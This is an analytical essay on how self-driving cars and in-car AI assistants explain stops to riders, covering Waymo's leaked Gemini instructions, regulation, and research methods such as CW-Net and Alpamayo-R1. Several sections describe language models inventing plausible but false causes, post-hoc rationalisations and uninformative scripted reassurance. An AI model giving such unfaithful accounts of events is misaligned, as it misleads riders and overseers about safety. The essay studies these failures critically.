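The assistant responds more warmly to praise. When a rider remarks that the ride is really smooth, the sample reply is that this is wonderful to hear and that the Waymo Driver is designed for a smooth and safe journey. That is also a comment on the driving, though a mild one. A rider going only by these replies would find that the assistant welcomes praise of the driving but won't discuss criticism of it.

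Elsewhere, the same document prohibits the assistant from inventing data that it needs for an answer but doesn't have. For example, if it looks up the car's speed and gets nothing back, it should say that the speed isn't available and offer the name of the street.

The instructions belonged to a version that Waymo had not released. Waymo spokesperson Julia Ilina told TechCrunch at the time that some of the features its team was developing "may or may not come to our rider experience". At least one feature changed before the launch. The assistant in the leaked document could not stop the car and had to direct riders to a button, whereas the released one accepts a spoken request to pull over. Electrek links the product to the leak but does not establish whether the rules on driving questions were kept, and neither Waymo nor Google addresses this in its announcement.

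Waymo says the released Gemini assistant has no real-time driving data, so it cannot faithfully explain a stop, whether or not it is allowed to. It is unclear how the assistant responds when a rider asks for an explanation. It might admit that it doesn't know, refer the rider to the screen, guess, or say that safety is the top priority.

### Should the assistant avoid the subject?

A language model that knows the street and the time of day but has no driving data can still give a convincing reason for a stop. Outside a school at half past three, it might say the car was waiting for children to cross when the car had actually stopped for a bin bag. Because the answer would come from the car's own speakers, the rider would have no reason to doubt it, and a blind rider would have no easy way to check it. She might then open the door, or decide not to call for help, because of something the model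 made up.

Invented answers could also create legal problems. Suppose a robotaxi brushes against a cyclist and the passenger asks what happened. If the assistant replies that the cyclist swerved, Waymo's own product has blamed the cyclist without evidence, and the passenger may repeat the claim to the police. Both the cyclist and Waymo's lawyers would have reason to prevent that. A passenger who needs an answer can call a Rider Support agent, who has live information about the trip. By this reasoning, the ban on speculation is sound, because an assistant that can't know what happened shouldn't try to explain it.

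The prescribed reassurance is harder to defend, because it is the same whatever has happened. Let F stand for "something is wrong with the car" and R for the assistant's reply. By Bayes' rule, a rider who has heard the reply should put the probability of a fault at

P(F | R) = P(F) × P(R | F) / P(R)

If the assistant is just as likely to give the reply (R) when the car is faulty (F) as when it is not, then P(R | F) equals P(R), and the reply should not change the rider's estimate of P(F). If one hard stop in fifty came from a fault (an invented figure), she should put the chance of a fault at 2% both before and after asking. Her perceived safety may well go up anyway, even though she has learned nothing about whether the car is faulty.

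The model answer can be worse than useless when a rider says "That seems close" and the car really is too close. It describes what the system is designed to do, which remains true even when the car passes within inches of a cyclist. It also covers only what the car sees, so it doesn't help a rider who is worried that the car has missed something.

Reassurance still has some value, and it isn't false. Most moments that alarm a first-time rider are probably ordinary driving, and a person who finds any ride without a driver strange may want a kind voice more than an analysis. Cabin crew also calm nervous flyers with general statements, without asking the cockpit about each bump. But they pass on what the pilot tells them too, and they don't pretend to have no information when the captain has announced turbulence for the next ten minutes.

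Waymo could do something similar at little risk. It already gives riders reasons for the car's behaviour in the status layer and reads them aloud through Assistive Audio, so it can't regard every statement about live driving as too dangerous to make. If the driving system passed its current status message to Gemini, the assistant could repeat "yielding to pedestrians" word for word without adding anything. It would have to decline follow-up questions, such as why the van didn't go round the pedestrians, because it might embellish the answer.

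An even simpler option, which needs no driving data, is for the assistant to say that it doesn't know why the car stopped and that the screen may show the reason. The leaked instructions list CarView, a live view of the car's surroundings, among the things riders can find on the screen. None of the approved replies to worried or critical riders mentions it, even though the ban on guessing would allow it.

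### What Tesla, Zoox and Apollo Go show

Tesla and Zoox describe their displays mainly in terms of the trip's progress. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide*, the touchscreen in its purpose-built robotaxi shows the trip's progress and expected end time, along with climate controls and entertainment. On its website, Tesla promises "critical ride information" on both the phone app and the touchscreen, and gives monitoring the trip's progress and requesting support as examples.

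Zoox's vehicle has a "Rider Screen" where riders can check their arrival time, location and route, and adjust the music and air. Its designers seem to share Waymo's wish to let people ignore the technology. Chris Stoffel, Zoox's director of industrial design, told Automotive Interiors World that the simplicity of the latest interior "does not demand a rider's attention", unlike many features of ordinary cars. The redesign also added a more vivid touchscreen.

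An arrival time and a route show riders where the car is going. A rider who sees the arrival time slip from 14:10 to 14:25 also knows that something is holding the car up, but neither display gives the reason for a particular stop. Tesla and Zoox may sometimes give one, because brochures and guides describe a normal trip and could easily leave out a status message that appears for eight seconds at a crosswalk. For a fair comparison, someone would need to ride in all three companies' cars through the same roadworks and record what the screens showed.

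The best evidence for Apollo Go is what Deng and He's interviewees remembered, since most of them had used it. Robotaxis in China evidently give some reasons, but "a bit complex" was too vague to be useful, and "sensor lost" was too technical to understand, even if it was the real reason. The interviewees recalled only a few messages, and Baidu, which runs Apollo Go, may have changed them since.

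### What the law requires operators to tell riders

European law contains two rights to an explanation of automated decisions, but neither fits a robotaxi's driving decisions well. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets people demand an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems for a decision that seriously affects them. These systems deal with matters such as hiring, credit and welfare benefits, and the Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle-approval law. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company uses their personal data to make a purely automated decision about them that has legal or similarly significant effects. A robotaxi company might owe a rider this information if its software closed her account, but software that stops the car for a bag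 in the road isn't using her data to make a decision about her.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates permits for automated passenger services. Permit holders must publish reports on how they protect their passengers and meet the needs of older and disabled people. Such a report could describe the messages inside the cars, but a rider could not use it to find out why her car stopped on a particular trip.

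The United Nations writes vehicle rules that many countries adopt. Its Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a driver remains available to take over, and the signals it requires inside the car are for that driver. UN negotiators have since worked on broader rules that would also cover cars with no driver. A duty to inform riders would fit better in those rules.

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes of automated cars in the United States. The reports go to the agency, not to the people who were on board. States add their own conditions, and California's are an example of how a duty to inform riders can work in practice. The state's Public Utilities Commission requires companies that carry passengers in driverless cars to have a Passenger Safety Plan. Companies must submit a new version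 for approval if they want to change their operations in a way that would materially affect the plan. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026) opens one such submission, made in January to add the Ojai vehicle and a larger service area. The public had 20 days to object.

The filing includes some of the information that would help riders judge how much to trust the car. Waymo is permitted to run its cars without a driver in any rain or fog, at any hour, but not when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. The cars tend to drive more slowly as fog thickens. A rider who knew this would be less puzzled by a slow trip on a foggy night, but few riders are likely to look for it in an attachment to a regulatory filing.

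According to the plan, Waymo notifies people when they open an account that they will be riding in driverless cars, and they have to agree to this. A safety video plays at the start of their first trip. During the ride, the screen shows the arrival time and destination, and gives instructions if something interrupts the trip. The plan also mentions telling riders why the car is yielding, but as an accessibility feature that they have to switch on in the app.

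## How can a car produce an explanation while it drives?

Researchers have published several methods for producing messages like Waymo's "yielding to pedestrians". One example shows how they differ. A robotaxi is travelling at 30 km/h along a street where a delivery van stands partly in the lane. A cyclist pulls out from behind the van, and the cameras capture a helmet, a shoulder and half a wheel. The planner stops the car. The rider can see the van but not the cyclist, so a useful message has to mention the cyclist and arrive while the rider is still wondering why the car stopped.

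### Fixed messages

The simplest method uses sentences written in advance. The planner outputs an action and, if designed to, the object that prompted it. A small program then looks up the pair in a table. For "yield" and "cyclist", it finds "Yielding to cyclist", which it shows on the screen or plays as a recording. The look-up takes almost no time, and the car can use only sentences that people have checked.

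*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) offers a useful starting point for deciding what goes in the table. It lists driving decisions that the chip maker's researchers drew up to label training videos. Seven are about speed, such as following the vehicle ahead or yielding, and eight are about position, such as changing lanes or moving over slightly within a lane. The definitions separate actions that may feel the same to a rider. For example, slowing down behind a cyclist riding ahead in the same lane is following, while slowing down for one who cuts across the car's path is yielding.

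Engineers can base the wording of explanations on ordinary speech. *X-Blocks* (2026) analyses how people explain driving actions and identifies sentence patterns and words that recur in particular driving contexts. Engineers could use these patterns and words to write one template for yielding and another for traffic lights.

*GridDriver* (Winter, Engel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research car whose software can light up 18 icons for things like following, watching or yielding. The icons can also trigger recorded phrases. A neural network calculates both the icons and the planned path from the same internal numbers. If the yielding icon lights up, the information behind it was available when the network planned the path, although the network may not have used it for planning.

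Fixed messages fail when the table has no suitable entry or the planner outputs no reason. If the perception software labels the half-hidden cyclist only as an unknown object, the best available message may be "Stopping for obstacle", and the rider will assume it means the van. An end-to-end planner may output only a path. The program would then have to guess the reason from nearby objects, and could wrongly choose the van because it is nearest.

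### Heat maps

A heat map colours the camera image to show which parts influenced the driving network, and it doesn't need a planner that outputs reasons. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues built a heat map into their end-to-end driving network (*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, 2018).

Ten times a second, the network takes the latest four frames from a camera behind the windscreen, each shrunk to 160 by 90 pixels. It divides the scene into a grid of 240 regions and summarises each region as a list of 64 numbers, v. It also gives each region a weight, a, and the weights add up to 1. It then combines the regions into a single summary:

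c = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₂₄₀v₂₄₀

The rest of the network calculates the driving command from c and the car's recent motion. To draw the heat map, the software lays the weights over the image, with red for the highest. If every region counted equally, each would have a weight of about 0.4%, so a region with 5% would stand out.

In the cyclist's case, the map might show a red patch at the rear edge of the van, where the helmet and wheel are visible. An engineer could learn from that, but the rider would see a coloured blob on a van and might well conclude that the van was the problem. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such a map narrows down the possible reasons without tying an action to a particular region, and that replaying it would be less convenient for passengers than hearing a sentence. Omeiza (2022), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations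 in Autonomous Driving*, also doubts that a heat map could give a passenger a clear message that calls for an immediate response.

A red region may also have had no effect on the driving. Its weight shows how much of its information entered the summary, but later calculations may have made little use of that information. An earlier method by Kim and Canny filters out patches that don't affect the output, and it removed about 60% of the highlighted pixels. Kim and colleagues left this filter for future work, so their maps may include many such patches.

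Making the maps clearer made the network worse at predicting what the human driver did. During training, the researchers could penalise the network for spreading its weights widely, which produced smaller and clearer red areas. The average error in predicted acceleration was 2.29 metres per second squared without the penalty, 2.68 with a moderate penalty and 5.02 with the strongest one.

### Sentences learned from human descriptions

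Kim and colleagues needed examples to produce sentences as well as maps, so they collected the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X) dataset, which contains 6,984 video clips and more than 77 hours of driving. The clips last about 40 seconds and come from dashboard cameras in cars with human drivers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched the clips while imagining they were driving instructors. They wrote what the driver was doing and why in separate boxes. In one entry, the car moves into the left lane because a school bus is stopping in front of it.

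A second network learned to write its own entries from these examples. It receives information from the images and the acceleration and change of course that the driving network has just calculated. It then writes a sentence one word at a time, giving the action first and then the reason. For the half-hidden cyclist, a good result would be "The car is stopping because a cyclist is crossing."

The researchers built several versions, which differ in how closely the writing network has to follow the driving network's weights. In the "strongly aligned" version, it works directly from the regions as the driving network weighted them. In the "weakly aligned" version, it has its own weights, b, but training penalises it for departing from the driving network's weights, a. The penalty grows with

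D = a₁ log(a₁/b₁) + a₂ log(a₂/b₂) + … + a₂₄₀ log(a₂₄₀/b₂₄₀)

D is zero when the two sets of weights are identical, and large when the writing network gives little weight to a region that the driving network weighted heavily. Another version omits this penalty, and the researchers call its sentences rationalisations because they justify the car's behaviour without drawing on what the driving network attended to.

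Suppose the driving network gives most weight to the cyclist's helmet. A freely rationalising network might focus on the van, which is bigger, and write that a van is blocking the road. The penalty D would push it towards the helmet. In a similar published example, the driving network had given weight to the vehicle in front. The aligned versions could refer to that vehicle moving slowly, but the free version left it out and wrote that the car was turning right.

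Alignment makes the two networks draw on the same part of the image, but the writing network can still misstate what is there or why it mattered. For example, it could use the region with the helmet but write "pedestrian".

Human judges found little difference between the versions. Three people rated each explanation for 250 stretches of video, and the researchers counted an explanation as correct if at least two judges did. The weakly aligned version scored 66.0%, free rationalisation 64.0% and strong alignment 62.4%, differences small enough that they could easily be chance. The aligned versions did better on automatic measures of how closely their reasons resembled the human ones. All three versions scored between 90% and 94% on sentences that only described the action, so the reasons were much harder to get right.

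Even the 66% measures only plausibility. The judges could compare a sentence with the video, but they couldn't see why the driving network had produced its command. The training examples have the same weakness, since onlookers wrote them and had to infer the drivers' reasons. When the image is unclear, such as when a van hides most of a cyclist, the network will probably give a common reason like traffic or a red light.

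### Reading the cause from driving data

Omeiza's method starts from what the driving system has recorded about the road users around it. To find out what a good explanation sounds like, Omeiza had a driving instructor comment aloud while driving around London. In three hours of video, which included 87 stops, the instructor usually described what was ahead, then his plan, and then made general remarks. When a lot was happening, he picked out the most relevant things. Omeiza proposes a sentence with three slots, for the action, the observations that led to it and the relevant road rule. For the cyclist, this could give "The car is stopping because a cyclist is crossing its lane, and it must give way."

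To fill the slots, the method describes each road user by type, action and position, for example "cyclist, crossing, own lane". It puts the descriptions for one moment in a table row, with columns for the car's own lane, the lanes in each direction, the traffic light and the car's next planned action. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, then uses this row to predict whether the car will stop, move on or change lane to the left or right. Each tree reaches its answer through a series of simple tests that a program can trace.

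For the cyclist, the explanation would take shape as follows:

1. The forest predicts "stop", and the program keeps the trees that gave this answer.
2. Among these, it selects the tree whose tests recur most often in the others.
3. It merges repeated tests of the same column. For example, "less than 50" and "less than 10" become "less than 10".
4. It estimates how much each column contributed to the prediction, by comparing predictions with and without that column in many combinations. It keeps the biggest contributor and any others that come close.
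5. It replaces the remaining tests with English phrases from a prepared list.

The program can also answer "what if" questions. It goes back from "stop" to the nearest fork that could have led to a different action and reverses the test there. The result might be that the car would have moved on if no cyclist had been crossing.

Each explanation comes with a measure of uncertainty called entropy:

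H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of training examples at the end of the tree's path that have a particular action. H is 0.47 if nine out of ten were stops and one was a move, and 1 if they were split evenly. The median in Omeiza's tests was 0.95, about what a 63% to 37% split would give, so a typical explanation was based on a fairly uncertain prediction.

The larger problem is that the forest stands in for the planner. Omeiza trained and tested it on 2,755 moments from the instructor's drives, and it predicted the right action in 75% of the test cases. When the prediction is wrong, the program explains something the car did not do. In one example, the car changed lanes to the right, but the forest predicted that it was simply moving on, and the explanation repeated the error. The 75% may also be too high, because Omeiza drew individual frames at random for training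 and testing, so nearly identical frames from the same manoeuvre could have ended up in both sets.

Even if the stand-in model predicts the planner's decision correctly, it could base that prediction on something other than what caused the decision. Omeiza therefore calls the results "approximate explanations" and does not claim that they are always faithful. A planner made of rules or decision trees would not need a stand-in model to explain its decisions.

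Another weakness is that the table may leave out the half-hidden cyclist. It has room for only one road user per lane, chosen partly by size and distance, and the van is both bigger and closer than the cyclist. If the van takes the place, the forest makes its prediction without information about the cyclist, and no later step can add her.

### Driving models that write their reasons

Language models can describe far more situations than a prepared list of phrases can. In 2023, Wayve, a British self-driving company, introduced LINGO-1, which commented on driving and answered questions about it but did not steer, so its commentary was post-hoc. Winter and colleagues note that its successor, LINGO-2, predicted a path and commented in real time on public roads.

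NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 writes its reason before it plans the path. It takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, and produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Another part of the model then uses the images, the motion and the internal record of the text to calculate 64 points along a path, a tenth of a second apart. For the cyclist, the text might read "Stop to yield to the cyclist coming out from behind the van", and the path would end in a stop. Because the text comes first, it can influence the stop, unlike a commentary written afterwards.

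To train the model, NVIDIA's researchers needed examples that gave the right reasons for a car's decisions. People who watch a whole clip can easily explain a decision by something that happened after it. A cyclist who first becomes visible five seconds into a clip can't be the reason the car braked three seconds earlier. Annotators therefore had to choose possible causes from the two seconds before a decision, and only then watched the next six to see what the car did. They also had to prefer the immediate cause, so a car that is third in the queue at a red light stops for the car in front rather than for the light. Human annotators and language models such as GPT-5 labelled video this way, and the full dataset has 700,000 segments.

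Writing reasons also seems to help the model drive. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for a version that only produced a path. This gives a company a motive to generate reasons even if riders never see them. Riders might need a reworded version, because many of the written reasons use "ego", the engineers' term for the vehicle whose software is driving.

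The text and the path can still disagree. In one example, the text described the car stopping at a sign and then driving on, but the path stopped halfway and never continued. When the researchers rewarded the model only for good reasoning, its texts scored higher but matched the path less often, so they had to reward agreement separately. Their check compares only the manoeuvres, so a text that gives the cyclist as the reason for stopping passes if the car stops, even if the model stopped for the van.

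GridDriver, the system with the icons, is another driving model that writes sentences. It turns images from six cameras into a map seen from above and passes this to a small language model, which plans three seconds ahead. On the road, it writes the sentence after planning the path, so the text can't influence that path. The researchers also tried the reverse order and inserted false warnings about pedestrians. The model then planned to cover about half a metre less over the three seconds, or more in one version, whether or not any pedestrians were there.

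Winter and colleagues used rules to generate the training sentences from labelled objects, maps and the car's motion. A reviewer checked sentences for 200 frames from a public dataset against the camera images, and judged 89.9% of the rule-generated sentences and 80.0% of those the model generated to be fully correct. In a correct published example, the system yields to a cyclist and a car at a junction. In an incorrect one, the car slowed near a dead end caused by roadworks, and the generated sentence gave a moving vehicle as the reason, although all the nearby cars were parked. The researchers suggest that the model learns to describe actions that fit the scene without finding their causes.

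The half-hidden cyclist would be a hard test for GridDriver. Each cell of its map covers about two metres by two metres, so the cyclist and the corner of the van could fall in the same cell. Even after the researchers adapted the perception software to their car, it found only 53% of pedestrians in their own recordings, and they give no figure for cyclists. If the software missed the cyclist, the explanation could mention her only by luck. GridDriver also did not steer in the road demonstration, so the passenger was reading explanations of a plan that the car was not following.

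### How much time is there?

At 30 km/h, a car travels 8.3 metres per second. If it brakes firmly, at 4 metres per second squared, it stops in about two seconds. A planner that updates ten times a second produces around 20 plans in that time, and each has to be ready before the next one is due.

Alpamayo-R1 barely meets this limit. NVIDIA reports that it takes 99 milliseconds in total on a powerful graphics card, including 70 to generate 40 tokens of reasoning. Without the reasoning text, the same calculation takes 29 milliseconds. The car travels about 80 centimetres in 99 milliseconds, compared with 24 centimetres in 29.

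On other hardware, the delay can be much longer. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a DGX Spark, a desktop machine for AI work, to time the version that NVIDIA released publicly. It took about four seconds to produce one reason and one path. It wrote roughly ten tokens a second and usually needed 11 to 20, so the text alone took one to two seconds. This isn't an exact comparison with the 99-millisecond figure, because both the underlying language model and the hardware were different. But a car at 30 km/h travels 33 metres in four seconds, and a robotaxi that had braked for the cyclist would have been stopped for two seconds by then.

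Jeon and colleagues point out that a slow model can still be useful alongside a fast planner that controls the car. The slow model's text would then be post-hoc unless the fast planner used it. They also cut the time to produce six alternative paths from 13.3 seconds to 4.1, mainly by having the model write one reason for all six. The paths varied about as much as before, but a reason that applies equally to all six doesn't explain why the car took one rather than another.

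GridDriver spreads the writing of each sentence over several planning cycles so that it doesn't delay the planner. In each cycle, it calculates a new plan and then adds a little to the current sentence. A plan takes 32.7 milliseconds on its own, each further token takes about 12 milliseconds, and an average sentence is finished after 153 milliseconds. In the research car, with the rest of the software running, the system produced 9.4 plans a second. The sentence is ready two cycles after the one it describes, or roughly a fifth of a second later.

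A rider would hardly notice that delay, but speaking the explanation takes much longer. At 150 words a minute, a ten-word sentence lasts four seconds, and the car makes nearly 40 more plans before the explanation of the first one ends.

### From a stream of decisions to one message

A self-driving car makes new plans too often to explain each one. Winter and colleagues report that frequent sentences and too many icons overwhelm the passenger. Their system keeps each sentence on the screen for at least two seconds, in which time the car makes about 19 plans, and uses icons for much of the routine information. They also advise against explaining the same long manoeuvre repeatedly.

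One way to time the messages is to send one only when the car's basic movement changes, for example from holding its speed to braking. NVIDIA's software uses this test to find decisions in its training videos, and a robotaxi could use it to trigger messages. The rider would get one when the car started braking for the cyclist, none for the next 20 plans that continued the stop, and perhaps another when the car moved off. But the program also has to track the reason for the action, which can change while the car stands still. If the cyclist rides away and a pedestrian steps out, the message should change even though the car has not moved.

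*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) uses a language model to decide when the car should explain its actions. In the paper's simulated taxi, riders can ask the car to drive faster, drive more carefully or stop. At each step, the model receives the rider's latest request, the car's action and a short description of the surroundings within 50 metres. It then outputs one of two tags, "explain" or "don't explain". Its instructions are to choose "explain" only when the car goes against the request, or delays it, for a clear safety reason. When it does, the software prompts the model for one or two friendly sentences about the most important nearby cause.

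A rider who had asked for a fast trip would get an explanation when the taxi stopped for the cyclist. A rider who had asked for a careful trip might not get one if the taxi braked smoothly, although she might be just as puzzled. The explanation could also be wrong, because the description covers the vehicle ahead, traffic lights and pedestrian crossings but not cyclists. The language model might pick a red light 40 metres further on when asked for the most important nearby cause.

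Braoui and colleagues judged the explanations by reading them, without ratings from riders. They found that messages about small changes of speed added little. One example they present as a success shows that a fluent explanation can be wrong. According to the message, the taxi was accelerating to merge smoothly with the traffic ahead, but the simulated road had one lane in each direction and the software could only change the car's speed, so the taxi was at most catching up with the car in front.

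A robotaxi can use more than one method. It could show "Yielding to cyclist" as soon as it starts braking and keep a longer explanation ready in case the rider asks for one. The short message would require the planner to output the reason for braking, and the longer explanation would need to use the same reason. Otherwise, the rider might get two different accounts of the same stop.

The table compares the methods. The times come from different machines and years, so they give only a rough idea of speed.

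| Method | Speed | Readability for a rider | Link to the real cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages | Almost instant | High, but with little detail | Direct if the planner outputs its reason; otherwise a guess |
| Heat maps | Available with each driving command, ten times a second | Low | Partial: they show where information came from, but not why it mattered |
| Text generators trained on human descriptions | No time reported; tested on recorded clips | High | Weak for free rationalisations; aligned versions at least draw on the same parts of the image |
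| Decision trees applied to driving data | No time reported | High, in set phrases | Direct if the planner itself uses trees or rules; approximate with a stand-in |
| Separate language models that comment on the drive | Depends on the model and hardware | High | Weak: they work from video or a summary, which may omit the cause |
| Driving models that write their reasons | From about a tenth of a second to four seconds | Fairly high, though some texts use engineers' terms | Possible if the text comes before the path, but the stated cause can still be wrong |

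## Does the explanation state the real cause?

Most ways of producing an explanation can give a reason that had no effect on how the car drove. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Motional, a robotaxi developer, tried to fix this by rebuilding the last stage of a learned planner. Their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, has to choose a path using scores for named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and people in the car can see the same scores. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues released the first version of their paper, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, in November 2024, and *Nature* published the final version on 2 September 2026. The experiments changed in between, so it matters which version a number comes from.

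### How CW-Net chooses a path

The planner compares several candidate paths. For each one, a neural network condenses the path and its surroundings into a list of numbers, z. In the original planner, a final layer, the reward layer R, turns z into a single score, and the car follows the path with the highest score. An engineer can see which path scored highest but not why, because the numbers in z have no labels.

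CW-Net takes out R and puts two parts in its place. A concept classifier, C, turns z into scores for a fixed list of concepts. A new reward layer, R′, then turns those scores into a score for the path:

score = R′(C(z))

R′ never receives z itself. Anything the network has worked out about a path can affect the choice only by changing a concept score.

Suppose there are just two concepts, "approaching stopped vehicle" (a) and "standing still" (b), each scored from 0 to 1, and R′ has learned the formula 5 − 6a − 3b. These numbers are invented, and the arithmetic in a real network is more complicated. The car has two paths to choose from:

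| Path | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Stop | 0.1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The car stops. If a had been 0.2 for driving on, that path would have scored 3.8 and the car would have chosen it. So the high vehicle score caused the stop, in the sense that changing it alone would have changed the decision. That score belongs to the path the car rejected, so it is easy to overlook when considering only what the car did.

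MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that CW-Net was trained on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each with several labelled concepts. The researchers also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions, so that adding explanations would not make the driving worse. This seems to have worked, as Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, puts the difference in driving capability between CW-Net and leading driving algorithms at less than 1%. Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the paper's senior authors, calls the explanations "causally faithful" and contrasts them with natural-language explanations that are understandable but may be inaccurate.

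### Three stops on a test track

Kenny and colleagues installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and ran it on a private track with a safety driver at the wheel. They used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps. Those gaps made it a good subject for explanations that expose mistakes, but the cases are little evidence of how often a current robotaxi would make such mistakes.

In one case, the car stopped near a drop-off zone, which looked like the reason, but the concepts pointed to parked cars instead. According to a footnote and a later section in the first version of the paper, the old reward layer R was still choosing the path in this case, while C interpreted z alongside it. The explanation was therefore post-hoc. It may well have been right, but the formula R′(C(z)) gives no assurance of that, because R′ did not choose the path.

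In the better-known case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the cause. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. According to Tomov, CW-Net's display showed that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle, which it had learned to do from its training data. An explanation can be faithful even if it describes a vehicle that doesn't exist, just as "stopping for a possible pedestrian" is faithful when the car has mistaken a bin bag for a pedestrian.

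Removing the cone was a useful test because the safety driver's theory predicted that the car would then drive on. The test does not rule out the cone as a cause, though, since the cone and the phantom vehicle might each have been enough to stop the car. An engineer could settle this by lowering the concept score for the vehicle and recalculating, but not by moving objects around the track.

In the third case, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver took this to mean it was handling cyclists properly. But the display gave "close to cyclist" a low score. According to The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the perception software had detected the cyclist, but nobody had set up the experimental planner to use information about cyclists. The planner was choosing paths that would have led to a collision, and a backup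 braking system kept overriding them.

MIT News implies that the explanations revealed all of this, including the emergency braking. In Tomov and The Rundown's more modest account, the low score made the safety driver more cautious, and later analysis found the backup system. This account fits the design better because CW-Net reads the planner's internal numbers, and the backup system isn't part of the planner. The display could show that the planner was not reacting to the cyclist, but not what had stopped the car.

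So an explanation of the planner does not always explain what the car did. If a rider had been in the back and asked why the car had stopped, the true answer would have been that the emergency brake reacted to a cyclist. A message based on the concept scores would have mentioned neither the brake nor the cyclist. If the software had been required to name a cause, it would have named the highest-scoring concept, and the message would have been false even if every score accurately recorded the planner's calculation.

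Engineers could fix this fairly easily by having the backup system report when it acts and giving that report priority over anything from the planner. Working out which other parts of the car also need to report their actions is harder. A remote employee may tell the car to wait, or a door sensor may keep it from setting off, and the planner's concepts would not explain either.

### What people learned from the concepts

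The first version of the paper also reports an online study in which 120 participants rated how strongly they agreed with a wrong mental model of the car. Their mean agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. The effect size, d, was 1.58, and few psychology experiments find one that large. This effect size is the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread.

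A result like that shows that people believed the explanations. Whether they were right to believe them depends on the cases the researchers chose. To their credit, Kenny and colleagues describe a fourth case, omitted from the main results, in which the concept on the display was not the cause of the car's behaviour. It still swayed participants, because they had no way of telling whether a concept was the real cause. The large effect would probably have appeared with any plausible label.

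A display could go wrong in this way even when R′ chooses the path. R′ receives all the scores at once and may give some of them almost no weight. If the invented planner above had a third concept, "near a crossing", with a score of 0.95 and a weight of zero, a display of the highest scores would put it at the top. To show the cause, the software would have to display the concept whose change would alter the decision, which may not be the one with the highest score.

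Predicting what a car will do next is a better test, because participants can be wrong. The Rundown reports two online studies from the *Nature* version. One had nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. The other had a separate group, 99 of whom passed the attention checks, and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. In both, people predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, and in the larger study this held for surprising events too. Giving the comparison group speed and steering data was sensible, because otherwise the concepts might have helped only because the other group had no information.

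The larger study used recordings from public roads around Las Vegas. According to The Rundown, a person was driving when the car made them, although Tomov's description of CW-Net running there in a car with an experienced safety driver sounds like a road test of the planner. If participants were predicting the movements in the recordings, the planner's concepts cannot have caused those movements. The concepts could still help participants predict them, because a human driver also brakes for a stopped lorry, and a rising score for "approaching stopped vehicle" is good warning of that. The study would then be evidence that the concepts are useful for forecasting, but not about whether they are the planner's real reasons.

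None of the participants was a robotaxi rider. The safety drivers had a brake pedal and a professional reason to care about the planner's mistakes, and the online participants were at home. According to The Rundown's summary, the project's web page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner, and notes that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display. Riders would have less time to read the display and less practice at it.

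### What is in a concept score?

CW-Net is wired so that the concept scores determine the path. The explanation's faithfulness also depends on whether each score measures the concept it is labeled with, which the wiring does not guarantee.

In the first version, the classifier was right only 23% of the time when it reported a concept, a measure called precision. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real cases found, was 0.31 out of 1. A classifier can have scores this low even if it is nearly always right when a concept is absent. Suppose the concept "stopped vehicle" applies in 10 moments out of 1,000. A classifier that found five of them and raised 17 false alarms in the other 990 would have a precision of 23% and an F1 of 0.31. Anyone watching the display would see 22 reports of a stopped vehicle, of which 17 were wrong. The Rundown notes that the supplementary results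 of the *Nature* version also show classification errors.

An explanation can be faithful even when it reports a false alarm, because R′ acts on the false alarm too. But the score may be mislabelled. If it is high in 22 moments and a stopped vehicle is present in only five of them, the planner may be repeatedly detecting vehicles that aren't there, or the score may be responding to something else the 22 moments have in common, such as a narrow lane. Likewise, the phantom stop beside the cone could be a case of "hallucinating a vehicle", or the score labelled "vehicle" could also rise for something that isn't a vehicle. Both readings fit the display equally well.

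The first version's F1 score for bicycles was 0.00, as one would expect if the planner received no information about cyclists, since C can find only what is in z. The detector's failure was therefore a fairly accurate sign that the planner lacked this information. But the detector would presumably have shown the same low score for every cyclist on every road, so the safety driver was right to become cautious about cyclists in general but could not have learned anything about that particular one.

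Networks with this structure, known as concept bottleneck models, have another problem that researchers call leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces it to the difference between hard labels, which the classifier has rounded to yes or no, and soft labels, which remain probabilities. Soft labels preserve some of the structure of the original data. To show this, the paper constructs an example in which the true yes-or-no label doesn't help predict the answer, so any help from its soft version must come from information the label doesn't name.

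In a car, leakage might work as follows. The planner in the invented example stops whenever the vehicle score a exceeds 0.6 for driving on. Suppose there are two streets, neither with a stopped vehicle. On the first, which is empty, a is 0.45. On the second, a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb, which raises a to 0.65. The car stops, and the display shows "approaching stopped vehicle", although the pedestrian caused the stop by raising the vehicle score. R′ was rewarded during training for imitating the old planner, so if a small rise in that score reliably indicates a pedestrian, training would favour using it.

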